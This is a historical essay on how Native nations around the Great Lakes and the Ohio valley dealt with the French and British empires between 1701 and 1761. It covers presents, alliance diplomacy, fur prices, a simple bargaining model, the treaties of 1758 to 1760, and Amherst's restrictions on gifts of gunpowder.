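# Native Nations After the Seven Years' War and the End of Anglo-French Competition

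## The Native nations and the two empires before 1754

In the first half of the eighteenth century, France and Britain both claimed the country around the Great Lakes and the upper Ohio River, but neither governed it. Native nations held nearly all the land, far outnumbered the Europeans who lived among them, and dealt with the two empires as allies, customers and sometimes enemies. Each empire made concessions to keep their friendship. It gave goods at councils, kept trade open on terms the nations would accept, held back at times from taking land, and in practice treated the nations as independent. The Seven Years' War, which began in the Ohio valley in 1754, ended the competition. The French army in Canada surrendered in 1760, and France ceded nearly all its claims east of the Mississippi to Britain in 1763. The nations of the interior now had one empire to deal with, and war followed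 almost at once. How far the loss of the second empire explains what happened to them depends on what the two empires had been giving them before, and why.

### Nations and villages

The French called the Great Lakes region the *pays d'en haut*, or upper country, because it lay upriver from Montreal. In *The Middle Ground*, Richard White (1991) defines it as the lakes, except for the southern shore of Lake Ontario, and the land west to the Mississippi and south to the Ohio. *Contact and Dispossession* (Tran 2020), a review of David Nichols's history of the region, gives its population at the start of the seventeenth century as 125,000 to 170,000 people. They belonged to more than a dozen nations and spoke languages from three unrelated families. European diseases and a long series of wars then reduced their numbers.

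The Odawa, Ojibwe, Potawatomi and Wyandot lived on the upper lakes. The first three spoke related Algonquian languages, and the Wyandot spoke an Iroquoian one. All four had traded, fought and intermarried with the French for generations, as had the Miami, Wea, Kickapoo, Mascouten and Piankashaw of the Illinois and Wabash country to the south-west. That region was so far from the British colonies that British troops would later struggle to reach it.

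Delawares (Lenape), Shawnees, Mingos and some Wyandots had moved into the upper Ohio valley earlier in the eighteenth century, largely to escape British, French and Iroquois domination. They felt little attachment to France. Many had already lost homes in the east to British colonists, whereas the Great Lakes nations had only heard of such losses.

The Six Nations, or Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) confederacy, lived east of all these, between Lake Ontario and the settlements of New York. Its members were the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga, Seneca and, from the 1720s, Tuscarora. In the seventeenth century their war parties had driven many of the lakes peoples westward as refugees. The Mingos, an offshoot of the confederacy, had settled on the Ohio.

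These names referred to peoples rather than governments. The Newberry Library in Chicago explains that people of one nation shared a language and a history but did not all live together or recognise the same leaders. Richard White treats the village as the real political unit, and a village usually contained people from several nations. Authority was local even among the Six Nations, the most tightly organised of these peoples. In *The History of the Five Indian Nations of Canada* (1747), Colden called each member nation "an absolute Republick by itself" and wrote that every fortified village within it governed its own affairs. The sachems, or civil leaders, held office only as long as people respected them, and never enforced a decision. Colden was a senior New York official whose title page described these nations as "dependent" on his province, so he had no motive to exaggerate their freedom.

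An Ojibwe leader named Peezhikee made the same point to American treaty commissioners in 1826. He told them that they could make their young men obey, while he had only the pipe, meaning persuasion over shared tobacco. An empire that wanted an ally therefore had to win over many leaders and keep their support. A treaty more or less bound the villages that had agreed to it, but no leader could promise that a whole nation would fight or stay at peace.

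### What the French and the British wanted

France wanted furs and military allies, and sent few colonists. By 1750 New France had well under a hundred thousand inhabitants, most of them along the St Lawrence. Jaenen (1984), in *The French Relationship with the Native Peoples of New France and Acadia*, points out that the colonists' farms stood on what had been a no man's land when they arrived, so French settlement and Native life seldom came into conflict. Geography and small numbers seem a safer explanation for these good relations than the national gift for friendship that French writers credited.

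The fur trade was only partly a business. By 1696, Jaenen reports, Canada was shipping more beaver than French hatters could use, and in 1705 the court came under pressure to shut the trade down for three years. The court kept buying because the trade held the alliances together and kept English competitors out. A French memorandum of 1717 argued that the Native nations would be either friends or foes of France, and that friends had to be supplied at prices they could afford. In 1735 an Iroquois leader said, "Trade and peace we take to be one thing."

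British traders also wanted furs, and Native customers preferred some of their goods. But the British mainland colonies held more than a million people by 1750, and many of them wanted farms. Fur traders needed Native hunters to stay where they were, while farmers cleared the woods those hunters lived from. The Ohio nations had seen this happen, so they were more welcoming to British traders than to British surveyors. The colonies also had no common policy. Until the mid-1750s each ran its own diplomacy, and some competed for western land.

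Both crowns claimed sovereignty over the interior, but in practice the French generally dealt with Native peoples as independent allies unless they had converted to Catholicism, according to Morin's *Ownership and indigenous territories in New France*.

### How presents worked

Presents were goods given at councils and forts to make or renew an alliance. The largest French distribution was at Montreal. Each spring the allied nations sent deputies there, and in May the governor travelled up from Quebec to meet them, settle the year's business and hand out cloth, tools, powder and shot in the king's name. Jaenen writes that officials adjusted the quantity to the number of people attending and the importance of the business and of the village. Officers at the western posts held similar but smaller ceremonies.

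At a council, a speaker made a proposal and handed over an object that embodied it. The French used the word *parole* for both the proposal and the object. There were customary presents for opening a council fire, consoling mourners and "covering" the dead, which meant compensating a family so that it would not take revenge. The most formal proposals came with wampum (belts or strings of shell beads). Recipients kept the wampum as a record, and refusing a belt meant rejecting the proposal.

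Trade began in a similar way. Claude-Charles Le Roy de La Potherie, a French official, described how a Native trading captain entered a fort with one or two companions, received a pipe and tobacco from the commander and smoked with him. The captain went out to tell his party how the French had received him, then came back with a present of a few choice pelts. The two sides inspected the goods and started bartering, outside the walls, only after this exchange of gifts. A feast and more tobacco followed.

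Native leaders gave away the presents they received. Trading captains shared theirs with their party until, in Jaenen's account, they often had little left but the hats that marked their office. Colden noticed that the leading men of the Six Nations were usually poorer than their neighbours, because they gave away everything they brought home from treaties and war. A leader who could not command his followers kept them partly by being generous, so having presents to give supported his standing. It also gave him a reason to stay on good terms with whoever supplied them. A man who sold Onontio's goods when he should have shared them was despised as a mere "chief of merchants".

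Bruce White's *Give Us a Little Milk* (1982), a study of the Ojibwe of Lake Superior, explains most fully what a giver could expect in return. The Ojibwe exchanged goods and services mainly with relatives, and those who wanted to deal with strangers made them relatives by exchanging things with them. If the exchange was even, the two sides became brothers. Ojibwe and Dakota hunters, whose nations were hostile, would make peace by swapping all their clothes. If one side gave much more, it took the role of a parent. To give without expecting an immediate return was to "pity" someone, which in Ojibwe usage came close to adopting him. The child owed the parent loyalty, up to defending him and avenging an attack on him. The parent owed the child continued care and could lose the title by failing to provide it.

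Minavavana, an Ojibwe leader, applied this reasoning to the British in 1761. According to the trader Alexander Henry, Minavavana said that his people had lost men fighting for their father, the king of France, and that either blood or presents could satisfy the spirits of the dead. The British king had sent no presents and made no treaty, "wherefore he and we are still at war". Some caution about the wider theory is warranted because Bruce White relies on nineteenth-century travellers and on anthropologists who worked in the 1930s, whereas Richard White deliberately tried not to read later customs into earlier periods. But Minavavana's speech dates from the period itself and fits the theory closely.

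Many nations also saw presents as payment for the use of land. Jaenen finds that by 1701 the French were giving presents in return for the right to station garrisons. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *King's Presents* lists separate presents for permission to build forts, trading posts and missions. eCampusOntario's *Indigenous and Colonial Relationships, Effects of Colonialism Part 2*, written in a First Nations voice, describes French presents as a sort of rent for the posts and a toll for safe passage.

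European officials had to fund the presents to their Native allies and saw very little come back. Governors complained to Versailles that the recipients gave no presents in return. Louis XIV agreed to keep paying but insisted that his allies regard the goods as royal charity, never "as the price of our friendship". In 1707 he ordered his officials to reduce presents gradually until they could stop them entirely. Jeffery Amherst, the British general who took over the French posts after 1760, regarded presents as bribery.

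The view that the presents were bribes had some basis. The Mi'kmaq of Acadia threatened to go over to the English unless the French made their presents annual, and Jaenen himself says that presents came close to bribes in times of intense competition. But allies and landlords also bargain. Whether the presents are called bribes or rent matters most when the giver stops, because a giver who stops paying rent and keeps the fort has taken the land, while one who stops paying a bribe loses a service.

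### Onontio and the Covenant Chain

The nations of the *pays d'en haut* called the French governor Onontio, "great mountain", a Mohawk translation of the name of an early governor, Charles de Montmagny. Each of his successors inherited the title and the role of father to the allied nations. The French liked the word "father" because a French father gave orders. An Ojibwe father, according to Bruce White, had much less authority over his children and was defined by providing for them. So both sides could use the word sincerely while meaning different things by it.

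In practice Onontio had to behave like the Native kind of father. He gave presents, settled quarrels between his children and covered their dead. Richard White argues that the French had the most power when they handed out goods and mediated patiently, which they themselves saw as weakness, and that they lost influence whenever a governor turned to force. French officers new to Canada often hated this work, and one of them, Louis Antoine de Bougainville, complained of its endless petty detail. The role was also risky because a father could not easily stay out of his children's wars, and Tran notes that the alliance repeatedly pulled France into them.

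The main British alliance was the Covenant Chain. It grew out of councils at Albany in the 1670s and tied the Six Nations to New York and later to other colonies. The partners called it a silver chain that would rust if neglected. Jacobs, in a study reissued in 2018, describes the presents that the frontier colonies gave between 1748 and 1763 to "brighten the chain of friendship". The Six Nations addressed the governor of New York as a brother, which implied equality and a more even exchange than Onontio's children expected from him.

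British officials also saw the Chain as a way to settle the affairs of the Ohio country by talking to the Six Nations alone. Colden claimed that all the nations around the Six Nations had submitted to them, paid them a yearly tribute in wampum and dared not make war or peace without Mohawk consent. The Ohio nations had good reason to reject this claim, since some of them had moved west to escape this kind of supervision.

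### The middle ground

Richard White called what the French and their allies built together the "middle ground." He meant partly a process in which people who could not force one another tried to persuade by appealing to what they took to be the other side's values. They often got those values wrong, and workable customs grew out of the mistakes. Onontio's fatherhood is a fair example. White also meant a place, the *pays d'en haut*, where such customs became rituals and offices that belonged fully to neither side. In a preface to the 2011 edition of *The Middle Ground*, he listed what such a place requires: an empire or state facing people who live without one, a rough balance of power, a need on each side for something the other has, and too little force on either side to compel the other.

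The phrase "middle ground" lost precision as it became popular. Deloria (2006), in *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, admits that he and others had begun using it for any sort of compromise. He returns the emphasis to the balance of power and doubts that the idea applies well to places that lacked one.

Other historians dispute whether the balance existed at all. Gilles Havard argues that the French dominated their allies, partly through mediation. Nichols, in Tran's summary, calls the region "native ground", where Native people kept the upper hand until 1795. The history of the presents counts against Havard. The king ordered cuts in 1707, but The Canadian Encyclopedia records that the amount rose every decade until the conquest, which would not have happened if he had mastered his allies. James Merrell, who studied Pennsylvania, found that misunderstanding there produced only more misunderstanding.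 Richard White replies that he never claimed otherwise, since his middle ground arose among the French and not the British.

Richard White does not mention a second empire in any of his four conditions. Rivalry certainly helped to meet them, because it made both France and Britain urgently need allies. But a nation that could burn forts and empty frontier settlements might also maintain a rough balance of power with a single empire. White dates the final collapse to when Native people lost the power to force whites to accommodate them, which he places under the American republic, decades after the French governor left.

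### The posts

Europeans held the interior through a few forts at the places where water routes narrowed. Fort Niagara guarded the passage between Lake Ontario and Lake Erie, where travellers had to carry boats and cargo overland around the falls. Most supplies for the western posts took this route, and the French kept Niagara open even though it lost money. Detroit, which Antoine de Lamothe Cadillac founded in 1701, stood at the far end of Lake Erie, on the strait leading to Lake Huron. French farms and Odawa, Potawatomi and Wyandot villages lay close by. Michilimackinac was farther north, on the strait between Lake Huron and Lake Michigan, in Ojibwe and Odawa country. Detroit and Michilimackinac were the two main depots of the western fur trade.

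Fort Pitt, at modern Pittsburgh, stood on a separate river system, at the forks where the Allegheny and the Monongahela join to form the Ohio. The forks were the gateway from Pennsylvania and Virginia to the west. They had no fort in 1753. The French built Fort Duquesne there in 1754, and the British built Fort Pitt after they took the site in 1758.

The Illinois posts lay farthest from British reach. Fort de Chartres, Kaskaskia and Cahokia stood near the Mississippi, while Vincennes and Ouiatenon stood on the Wabash. A short portage near modern Fort Wayne connected the Wabash to Lake Erie by way of the Maumee River. Goods could also come up the Mississippi from New Orleans, so French traders in the Illinois country could keep supplying their Native neighbours after Canada fell. British troops occupied Ouiatenon in 1761, but no British garrison reached the posts near the Mississippi until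 1765.

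## What France and Britain paid for Native support, 1701–1760

The Five Nations, later the Six Nations, fought New France from 1689 to 1697 with little English help and lost. Mohawk, Oneida and Onondaga towns burned during the French campaigns. After this defeat, the Five Nations made agreements with both empires in the summer of 1701. At Montreal, their delegates made peace with the French governor and his Native allies and promised to stay neutral in any war between France and England. At Albany, other delegates gave the English king a deed to western hunting lands that the Five Nations no longer controlled and asked him to protect their use of the land.

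The Six Nations' neutrality gave officials in Montreal and Albany a reason to keep giving them presents, since each side feared that the other would win the confederacy over. Desbarats (1993), in *Colonial Government Finances in New France, 1700-1750*, found evidence of this in the royal accounts. In 1729 French officials at Montreal gave the Six Nations more food than they gave Sault-Saint-Louis, a nearby Catholic Iroquois village whose warriors fought for France. In 1741, when another war with Britain seemed likely, they spent about 6,500 livres on presents for the confederacy. New York offered cheaper cloth and its own presents. Peter Wraxall, New York's secretary for Indian affairs, wrote in 1754 that keeping a balance between the British and the French was the ruling principle of Native politics.

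Neutrality had drawbacks for the Six Nations. By 1727 the French had a stone fort at Niagara and the British had one at Oswego, on the southern shore of Lake Ontario. Both stood on land that the Six Nations claimed, and some of their leaders had consented to each. The member nations also disagreed about how neutral to be. The Senecas lived near Niagara and often leaned towards the French, while the Mohawks lived near Albany. In 1746 William Johnson, an Irish-born trader who lived among the Mohawks, took charge of New York's dealings with the confederacy. In a memorial that croton.news reprints, he took credit for persuading the Six Nations to "take up the Hatchet" against France. Most of those who did so were Mohawks.

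Seven years later, the Mohawks got Britain's attention by threatening to leave the alliance. In June 1753 their spokesman Hendrick told the governor of New York that land frauds had broken the Covenant Chain. The Board of Trade in London, which supervised the colonies, responded by ordering a joint conference to repair it. The colonies met the Six Nations at Albany in 1754, gave them a large present and promised to look into the frauds.

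### The contest for the Ohio

The Ohio nations had more to gain from a second empire than the Six Nations did, because they had seen little of either France or Britain until the 1740s. During the war between the two empires from 1744 to 1748, the British navy cut the supply of goods to Canada, prices at the French posts rose, and traders from Pennsylvania moved in with cheaper goods. A Miami leader named Memeskia broke with the French and settled at Pickawillany, on the Great Miami River in what is now western Ohio. His town became a centre of British trade and drew families away from the French posts.

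Pennsylvania backed its traders with presents. In April 1748 the province sent the trader George Croghan to the Ohio with powder, lead, vermilion, knives and tobacco, partly in thanks for a French scalp that Ohio warriors had sent to Philadelphia. WeRelate's *George Croghan*, a genealogical page, puts the present's value at £224 5s. Conrad Weiser, the province's chief interpreter, followed in the autumn, and ExplorePAHistory's *Conrad Weiser's Diplomacy with the Ohio Indians, 1748* prints a speech he gave there for Pennsylvania and Virginia. A letter in the Maryland State Archives asks Maryland to contribute to a joint present, for fear that the Ohio nations would "go over to the French" for lack of encouragement.

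The French tried persuasion first. In 1749 an officer named Pierre-Joseph Céloron led an expedition down the Ohio, where he buried lead plates asserting the king's title and urged the villages to send the British traders away. Croghan reached Logstown, the main trading village on the upper Ohio, just after Céloron had passed. According to *Early Western Travels*, a collection of frontier journals, he undid much of Céloron's work there. Richard White (2012), in *The clash of empires*, a chapter of *The Middle Ground*, describes how French officials came to fear that the British could use Pickawillany to cut Canada off from Louisiana. Johnson called the Ohio nations the Native allies most worth courting on the continent, and wrote that Britain would be to blame if it lost them.

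In June 1752 the French turned to force instead of offering more goods. About 200 Odawa and Ojibwe warriors under French leadership attacked Pickawillany. *Holding the line* (Watson, 2012) reports that they killed many of its people and one trader, and captured six more. Memeskia was among the dead. Most British traders fled the region, and Watson writes that its Native people then had to join the French or starve. "Starve" is probably too strong, since the villages grew their own corn, but they needed powder and cloth, which only the French could now supply. Neither Pennsylvania nor Virginia sent soldiers to help the Miami, who returned to the French alliance.

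Anglo-French rivalry had therefore brought Pickawillany about five years of cheap goods, and then an attack. The French could not match British prices, but they could still destroy the town where the British traded. The raid depended on the Odawa and Ojibwe, who were still attached to Onontio and had their own reasons to discipline a Miami town that had left him.

British presents came with a different danger, because the British wanted land. In the same spring Virginia's commissioners travelled to Logstown with what they called the King's Present. Teaching Legal History's *Treaty of Logstown (1752)* prints their account, in which Delaware riders met them on the road and smoked with them before talks began. Virginia wanted the Ohio villages to accept an earlier land cession by the Six Nations and to allow a fort at the forks of the Ohio. The Ohio Company, a group of Virginia speculators,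 held a grant of 200,000 acres nearby, which Watson notes it could keep only if it built a town and a fort. Robert Dinwiddie, who governed Virginia, owned shares in the company. When the French occupied the forks in 1754 and defeated a small Virginian force under George Washington, most of the Ohio nations tolerated the French presence. Watson argues that they did so because the French seemed more likely to leave them their hunting grounds.

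### What the presents cost

The French accounts are the best evidence of what an empire spent on alliances, though they have gaps. Gilles Hocquart, the intendant (chief financial official) of Canada, kept separate figures for presents from 1729 to 1744, after the naval minister had complained for years that nobody could tell him the total. Desbarats reconstructs the figures below, in livres (about 24 to the pound sterling).

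| Year | Presents | Missions and tool repair | Western raids and expeditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1731 | 20,015 | 22,700 | none listed | 42,715 |
| 1734 | 16,655 | 22,700 | none listed | 39,355 |
| 1739 | 23,960 | 22,700 | 94,001 | 140,661 |
| 1742 | 76,637 | 22,700 | 2,657 | 101,994 |
| 1744 | 60,099 | 22,700 | 13,167 | 95,966 |

In peaceful years, about 6 per cent of the French Crown's spending in Canada went towards securing Native support. Presents alone cost roughly £700 to £1,150 sterling a year in the 1730s. On Île Royale (Cape Breton), where the French courted the Mi'kmaq, the share never rose above 3 per cent, and the presents were worth about one month of a soldier's pay per warrior. The Canadian figures are somewhat low because they omit presents that post commanders and fur traders gave on their own account.

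Rivalry explains part of the jump after 1740. Jean-Frédéric Phélypeaux, comte de Maurepas, the naval minister, habitually scolded Hocquart for overspending. But he said almost nothing about 40,000 livres of unauthorised presents in 1741, because he believed that war with England was close and feared losing allies. The other cause was hunger after two corn harvests failed in a row, and food made up more than half of the presents in 1742. An earlier war had produced a similar rise. In 1707, when the allowance was 6,000 livres, Louis XIV ordered his officials to phase presents out. In 1709, with France and England at war, they spent 20,861 livres.

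Presents were cheap compared with soldiers. Desbarats estimates that at least 600 Native allies served out of Montreal during the first eight months of 1747, and that the Crown paid them less than 18,000 livres. The same number of French naval troops would have drawn 73,760 livres in pay, excluding food and clothing. Equipment, feasts, rations for families and recruiting in the west raised the full cost of the allies to over 90,000 livres, but fitting out two warships to bring soldiers from France would have cost more than 200,000. Hocquart complained bitterly about the expense of Native war parties but never calculated what he would have had to pay without them.

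No comparable series exists for the British side, because each colony paid for its own diplomacy. According to Bookshare's synopsis of Jacobs's study, *Diplomacy and Indian Gifts*, both empires spent thousands of pounds sterling. Individual presents could be small. Johnson said that £600 of presents to the western nations in the 1740s had led them to offer to fight the French. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography records that he supplied the garrison at Oswego with £7,773 worth of goods and services, in New York currency, between 1746 and 1751, and that he padded his accounts. The true cost of keeping this one small fort was therefore lower, but still well above most presents.

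### Fur prices on Hudson Bay

Totals like these cannot show whether competition raised what Native people received, because war, famine and the number of allies changed at the same time. Fur prices are a better test. The Hudson's Bay Company, an English chartered company, bought furs at posts along the bay and kept unusually full records. The economists Carlos and Lewis used these records to build an index of the European goods Native sellers received for their furs.

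At Fort Albany, on James Bay, the price index stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731. In 1732 it jumped to 81, a rise of about 16 per cent, as the French trader and explorer La Vérendrye entered the region. At York Factory, farther north-west, the index settled at about 70 from 1724 and jumped in 1738, the year La Vérendrye set up a post in the area that supplied the factory. Prices at both posts kept rising afterwards. The company told its managers to trade on better terms than the official price list when they could. Native traders played the French and British off against each other when possible.

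The increases may also have happened because European hatters were paying more for beaver, a reason Carlos and Lewis give alongside French competition. The average London price of a pelt was between 5 and 5.5 shillings for most of the years from 1713 to 1722, generally between 7 and 9 from 1723 to 1745, and above 12 for much of the period after that.

The timing suggests that French competition mattered a good deal. London prices were higher in 1729 and 1730 than in 1732, yet Fort Albany did not raise the prices it paid for furs until La Vérendrye came. The two posts sold their furs in the same London market but raised their prices six years apart, each when the French reached its suppliers. The strong London market allowed the company to pay more, but it seems to have done so because it had to compete with the French. The two causes are harder to separate for the later increases, since London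 prices rose steeply after 1745.

Higher prices also led hunters to kill beaver faster than the animals could reproduce. York Factory took an average of 34,300 pelts a year from 1740 to 1743, but only 15,500 a year in the 1760s. Carlos and Lewis estimate that the beaver population fell to about half the level that would have supported the largest sustainable harvest.

After the conquest of Canada, Scottish and English merchants took over the Montreal trade and kept competing with the Hudson's Bay Company for furs. Hunters in the north still had two buyers, but both were now British, and neither could offer them a military alliance against the British Crown, as a rival empire could.

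### A bargaining model

The historians Jeremy Adelman and Stephen Aron have argued in general terms that Native peoples lost room to manoeuvre when one power replaced several rivals. A simple model, using only invented numbers, shows how this could happen and how a war might follow.

Suppose a nation's support is worth 100 to Britain and 80 to France, including the value to each of keeping the nation from helping the other. France will pay up to 80, so Britain has to offer slightly more, say 81, which still leaves Britain 19 ahead. The nation's outside option, meaning what it could get by walking away from Britain, sets the price. If France valued the nation's support at only 30, Britain could win it for 31, even though it was still worth 100 to Britain.

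Once France is gone, the nation loses the outside option of a French alliance, and Britain no longer has to outbid anyone. Britain may still have to pay for peace, because the nation can do harm by burning forts and driving out settlers. If fighting is worth 20 to the nation, after subtracting its own losses, and would cost Britain 40, any payment between 20 and 40 leaves both sides better off than a war. If Britain can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer about 21. If the two sides split the difference, they will settle on 30.

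The British commander makes the offer, and he has to guess what a war would cost Britain. If he guesses 5, he will pay no more than 5 to avoid one. The nation does better by fighting, so it fights, and Britain loses 40 when it could have bought peace for 21. In symbols, let *w* be what fighting is worth to the nation, *c* what it would cost Britain, and *e* the commander's estimate of *c*. Peace is affordable whenever *w* is less than *c*, but war still comes if *e* is less than *w*.

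In the model, the loss of concessions and the war have separate causes. The end of Anglo-French rivalry cuts the payment from 81 to between 20 and 40, even if British officers judge everything correctly. The commander's mistake causes the war. If fighting corrects his estimate, the payment should recover to between 20 and 40, but not to 81.

In 1728 the king's budget for Canada provided for peace talks with the Fox, a nation west of Lake Michigan that had long fought France's allies, and for a war if the talks failed. Desbarats reports that the talks were expected to cost 2,000 livres and the war thirty times as much. The governor sent an army that year, and the accounts for western expeditions came to about 95,000 livres. The French had considered paying the Fox mainly because fighting them was expensive, rather than because of competition with Britain.

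The model omits Native political divisions, which appeared repeatedly in the first half of the century. Mohawks fought for Britain while Senecas kept up their ties with Niagara, and Memeskia left the French alliance while other Miamis stayed in it. Because no single party controlled a nation's support, an empire could often win the friendship of a few villages and do without the rest. Empires also competed by force, as in the attack on Pickawillany, but in the model they compete only by offering more. Finally, the model treats the value of fighting as fixed, although Native warriors needed powder from Europeans. The departure of the French could therefore weaken a nation's capacity to harm as well as take away its alternative ally.

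Presents also sustained relationships. If an auction had set the price of support, France should have been paying close to what its allies were worth, but its payments in 1747 fell far short of that. Many of the allies were fighting for Onontio, the French governor they called father, and would not have changed sides for a slightly larger present. This loyalty also made it dangerous to stop giving presents, since a father who no longer provided could lose his claim to it. Ending presents could make war more attractive to a nation than it had been before, and a commander who thought of them as prices would not foresee this.

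### The promises of 1758

Britain began the Seven Years' War by offering the Ohio nations very little. In 1755 General Edward Braddock marched an army towards Fort Duquesne, the French post at the forks of the Ohio. The Delaware leader Shingas asked him what would happen to the land if the Ohio nations helped to drive the French out. According to Shingas's account, as a captive later reported it, Braddock answered that no "Savage" would inherit it. Nearly all the Ohio warriors left him. In July a force made up mostly of France's Native allies destroyed his army near the Monongahela. Delaware and Shawnee war parties then attacked frontier settlements in Pennsylvania and Virginia for three years, killing or capturing well over a thousand colonists.

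Watson traces how ministers in London blamed the colonies, concluding that land fraud and abuses in the fur trade had driven away the army's Native allies and that the Crown should manage relations with Native nations itself. The Crown set up the Indian Department, with Johnson in charge in the north, and placed it under the army's commander-in-chief, who therefore decided both how to fight the Native nations and how much to give them.

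In 1758 General John Forbes was cutting a new road across Pennsylvania towards Fort Duquesne, and he badly wanted the Ohio warriors to stay at home. The province sent Christian Frederick Post, a Moravian missionary who had married into a Delaware family, to talk to them. The Delawares asked him why the British and the French did not fight in Europe or at sea. "Why do you come to fight on our land?" they said, and told him everyone believed the British meant to settle it. They did not trust the French much more. Richard White quotes a story recorded by a Pennsylvania trader in 1762. Before the war, people in a town on the Allegheny had killed a rat, and their elders took it as a sign that either the French or the British would get the land, because their grandfathers had found a rat on the Delaware River before the colonists came there.

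In October 1758, more than 500 Native people from thirteen nations met the governors of Pennsylvania and New Jersey at Easton, on the Delaware River. Under the Treaty of Easton, the Penn family, who owned Pennsylvania, gave back the land west of the Appalachians that their agents had bought from the Six Nations in 1754. The colony promised not to settle there without Native consent. It also agreed to send the king a Delaware complaint about an older fraud, the Walking Purchase of 1737. New Jersey paid to settle Native land claims within its own borders. In return, the Delawares and their allies made peace.

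Post carried the news west in November, and the Ohio Delawares accepted the peace. The French commander now had few warriors left. He was also short of food because a British force had destroyed Fort Frontenac, on his supply route, in August. On 24 November he blew up Fort Duquesne and left. Forbes's army occupied the ruins the next day.

At Easton the Ohio nations had both kinds of leverage, since they could stay with the French and had shown how much damage their raids could do. The treaty therefore does not show which moved the British more. The Penns made the main concession, the return of land, to the Six Nations rather than directly to the Ohio nations, though many people in the Ohio country rejected the Six Nations' authority there.

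British officers and envoys also assured the Ohio nations that the army had come to expel the French and would leave once it had beaten them. They said this aloud at councils, and no treaty set a date for leaving. In December 1758 Colonel Henry Bouquet told Delaware leaders at the forks that the British had come to open a large trade and had no wish to seize their hunting country. He also wanted to leave 200 men there for the winter. Croghan, who was interpreting, reported that the Delawares had agreed, but Post wrote in his journal that the leaders told him they had asked the British three times to go back over the mountains.

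In 1759 the army began building Fort Pitt at the forks, far larger than a trading post needed to be. In August 1760 General Robert Monckton held a large council there and read a message from Jeffery Amherst, by then the commander-in-chief. Amherst said that the king did not mean to take Native land and offered to pay for ground around the forts where the garrisons could grow food, but he did not say that the garrisons would leave. Watson treats the occupation that followed as a breach of Britain's wartime promises.

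### The road to Montreal

The Six Nations gave up their neutrality as the French began to lose. In July 1759 around 900 of their warriors joined the British siege of Fort Niagara, and the Iroquois inside the fort persuaded the French commander to let them leave before the final battle. The confederacy helped the British because the Treaty of Easton had recognised its claim to the Ohio lands and a British victory seemed likely to restore its influence there. But the capture of Niagara cut the French off from the west and hastened the end of the competition that had made the confederacy's friendship valuable.

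In the summer of 1760 three British armies closed in on Montreal. Amherst led the largest, about 10,000 men, down the St Lawrence from Lake Ontario, accompanied by Johnson and some 700 Six Nations warriors. The last part of the route ran through dangerous rapids, past the villages of Catholic Iroquois and other Native allies of France. Warriors from these villages knew the river and could have attacked the boats in the rapids, where the soldiers were least able to defend themselves.

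Johnson had already sent messages to the villages through their relatives in the Six Nations. Late in August, after Amherst had taken Fort Lévis above the rapids, their delegates met Johnson nearby and agreed to stay out of the fighting. In return he promised them peace, safe possession of their lands, and free practice of their religion. Johnson estimated that the agreement deprived the French of about 800 fighting men. Some of these men guided the British boats. Amherst lost 84 men in the rapids and almost none to enemy attack along the river.

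Amherst showed little sign of valuing Native help. He refused to let Johnson's warriors plunder Fort Lévis, and most of them went home. General James Murray, who was approaching from Quebec, made a separate peace with the Huron-Wendat of Lorette on 5 September. Murray gave them a short signed document that guaranteed their safe return home, the free exercise of their religion and customs, and the right to trade with British garrisons. In 1990 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the document was a treaty.

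The marquis de Vaudreuil, governor of New France and the last Onontio, surrendered Montreal and the rest of Canada on 8 September 1760. He had drafted the terms, and Amherst wrote his answers beside them. Article 40 provided that France's Native allies "shall be maintained in the Lands they inhabit" if they chose to stay, and that nobody should trouble them for having fought for France. They could also practise their religion and keep their missionaries. Amherst granted all of it except a clause that would have let future French bishops send new missionaries.

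The surrender also covered Detroit, Michilimackinac and the other French posts on the lakes, where British troops had not yet arrived. No Native leader signed it. Article 40 protected the lands that France's allies inhabited but did not define those lands, and it contained nothing about presents, the price of goods, or whether the British could keep soldiers in the west.

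## Gifts, gunpowder and forts after the French surrender, 1760–1763

In the autumn of 1760 Amherst sent troops west from Montreal to take over the French posts on the lakes. Captain Donald Campbell commanded at Detroit that winter, and British soldiers reached Michilimackinac in September 1761. The government in London wanted a cheap peace with the Native nations but left Amherst to decide how to get it. As commander-in-chief he controlled both the garrisons and Johnson's Indian Department. Watson, whose study draws heavily on Amherst's letters, finds that he set out to change the army's dealings with Native people as soon as the fighting stopped.

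### Gunpowder

On 2 November 1760, eight weeks after the surrender, Amherst answered an officer, William Walters, who had asked how much ammunition to give Native people. "The less the better," Amherst wrote, adding that they would do no more mischief as long as they went without it, "for they cannot now get any Ammunition Elsewhere".

Few documents tie a withdrawn concession to the French defeat so directly. A British general could have wanted to disarm possible enemies at any time, as Amherst did, but in 1755 a hunter who was refused powder would just have gone to a French post. Now Amherst expected a refusal to work. Later that month he told General Monckton that Britain could always "reduce them to our terms" by cutting off all goods. *'To Keep Them in Proper Subjection'* (Farrell, 1985) quotes this letter and another remark by Amherst, that whatever power supplied the nations' wants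 "must have them in subjection".

Amherst overstated the British monopoly, since French traders in the Illinois country could still supply powder. He himself expected French officers there and in Louisiana to incite Native warriors against the British frontier. But a hunter near Detroit or Fort Pitt would have had to travel far for French powder, and British officers kept watch on the French settlers around the lakes. Lieutenant William Leslye told all the inhabitants of Michilimackinac to surrender their arms in his *Order Michilimackinac* of 30 September 1761, two days after the British took over that post.

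Hunters needed powder to feed their families and to take the pelts they exchanged for cloth and tools. Watson thinks the shortage put them at risk of starving, because most had given up bows long before. Their villages also grew corn, so the danger was probably greatest during the winter hunt. Amherst wanted Native men to hunt more, but he was making it harder for them to do so. In September 1762 he told Johnson that industrious hunters could barter skins for powder, so he may have intended traders to sell the powder officers no longer gave away. But hunters needed powder to get skins in the first place, and Farrell describes British limits on both sales and gifts of ammunition.

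Campbell tried to keep the policy secret. In October 1761 he wrote to Colonel Bouquet at Fort Pitt that if Native people knew Amherst's views on keeping them short of powder, it would be "impossible to keep them in temper". According to Farrell, Campbell did not even tell his Canadian interpreters. Secrecy became harder as Amherst tightened his control. From September 1762 Johnson had to ask Amherst in advance for any powder he wanted to give as a gift. The next month Croghan noted that Native parties passing Fort Pitt were asking for powder and that Bouquet would not supply it without an order from Amherst.

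### Presents and trade

On 12 February 1761 Johnson advised Amherst to keep the western nations friendly through courteous officers and an open, regulated trade. He considered a 50 per cent mark-up at the western posts a fair profit. Amherst agreed about courtesy and trade, but in his reply of 22 February he ruled out buying good behaviour. Men of any race who behaved badly should be "punished, but not bribed". He also did not see why the Crown should pay for supplies that Native hunters could buy from traders. In June he told Johnson that he never intended to try to win Native friendship with presents, and in August he complained that "the more they get the more they ask". Officers could still hand out small tokens, but they could no longer make the large distributions of the war years.

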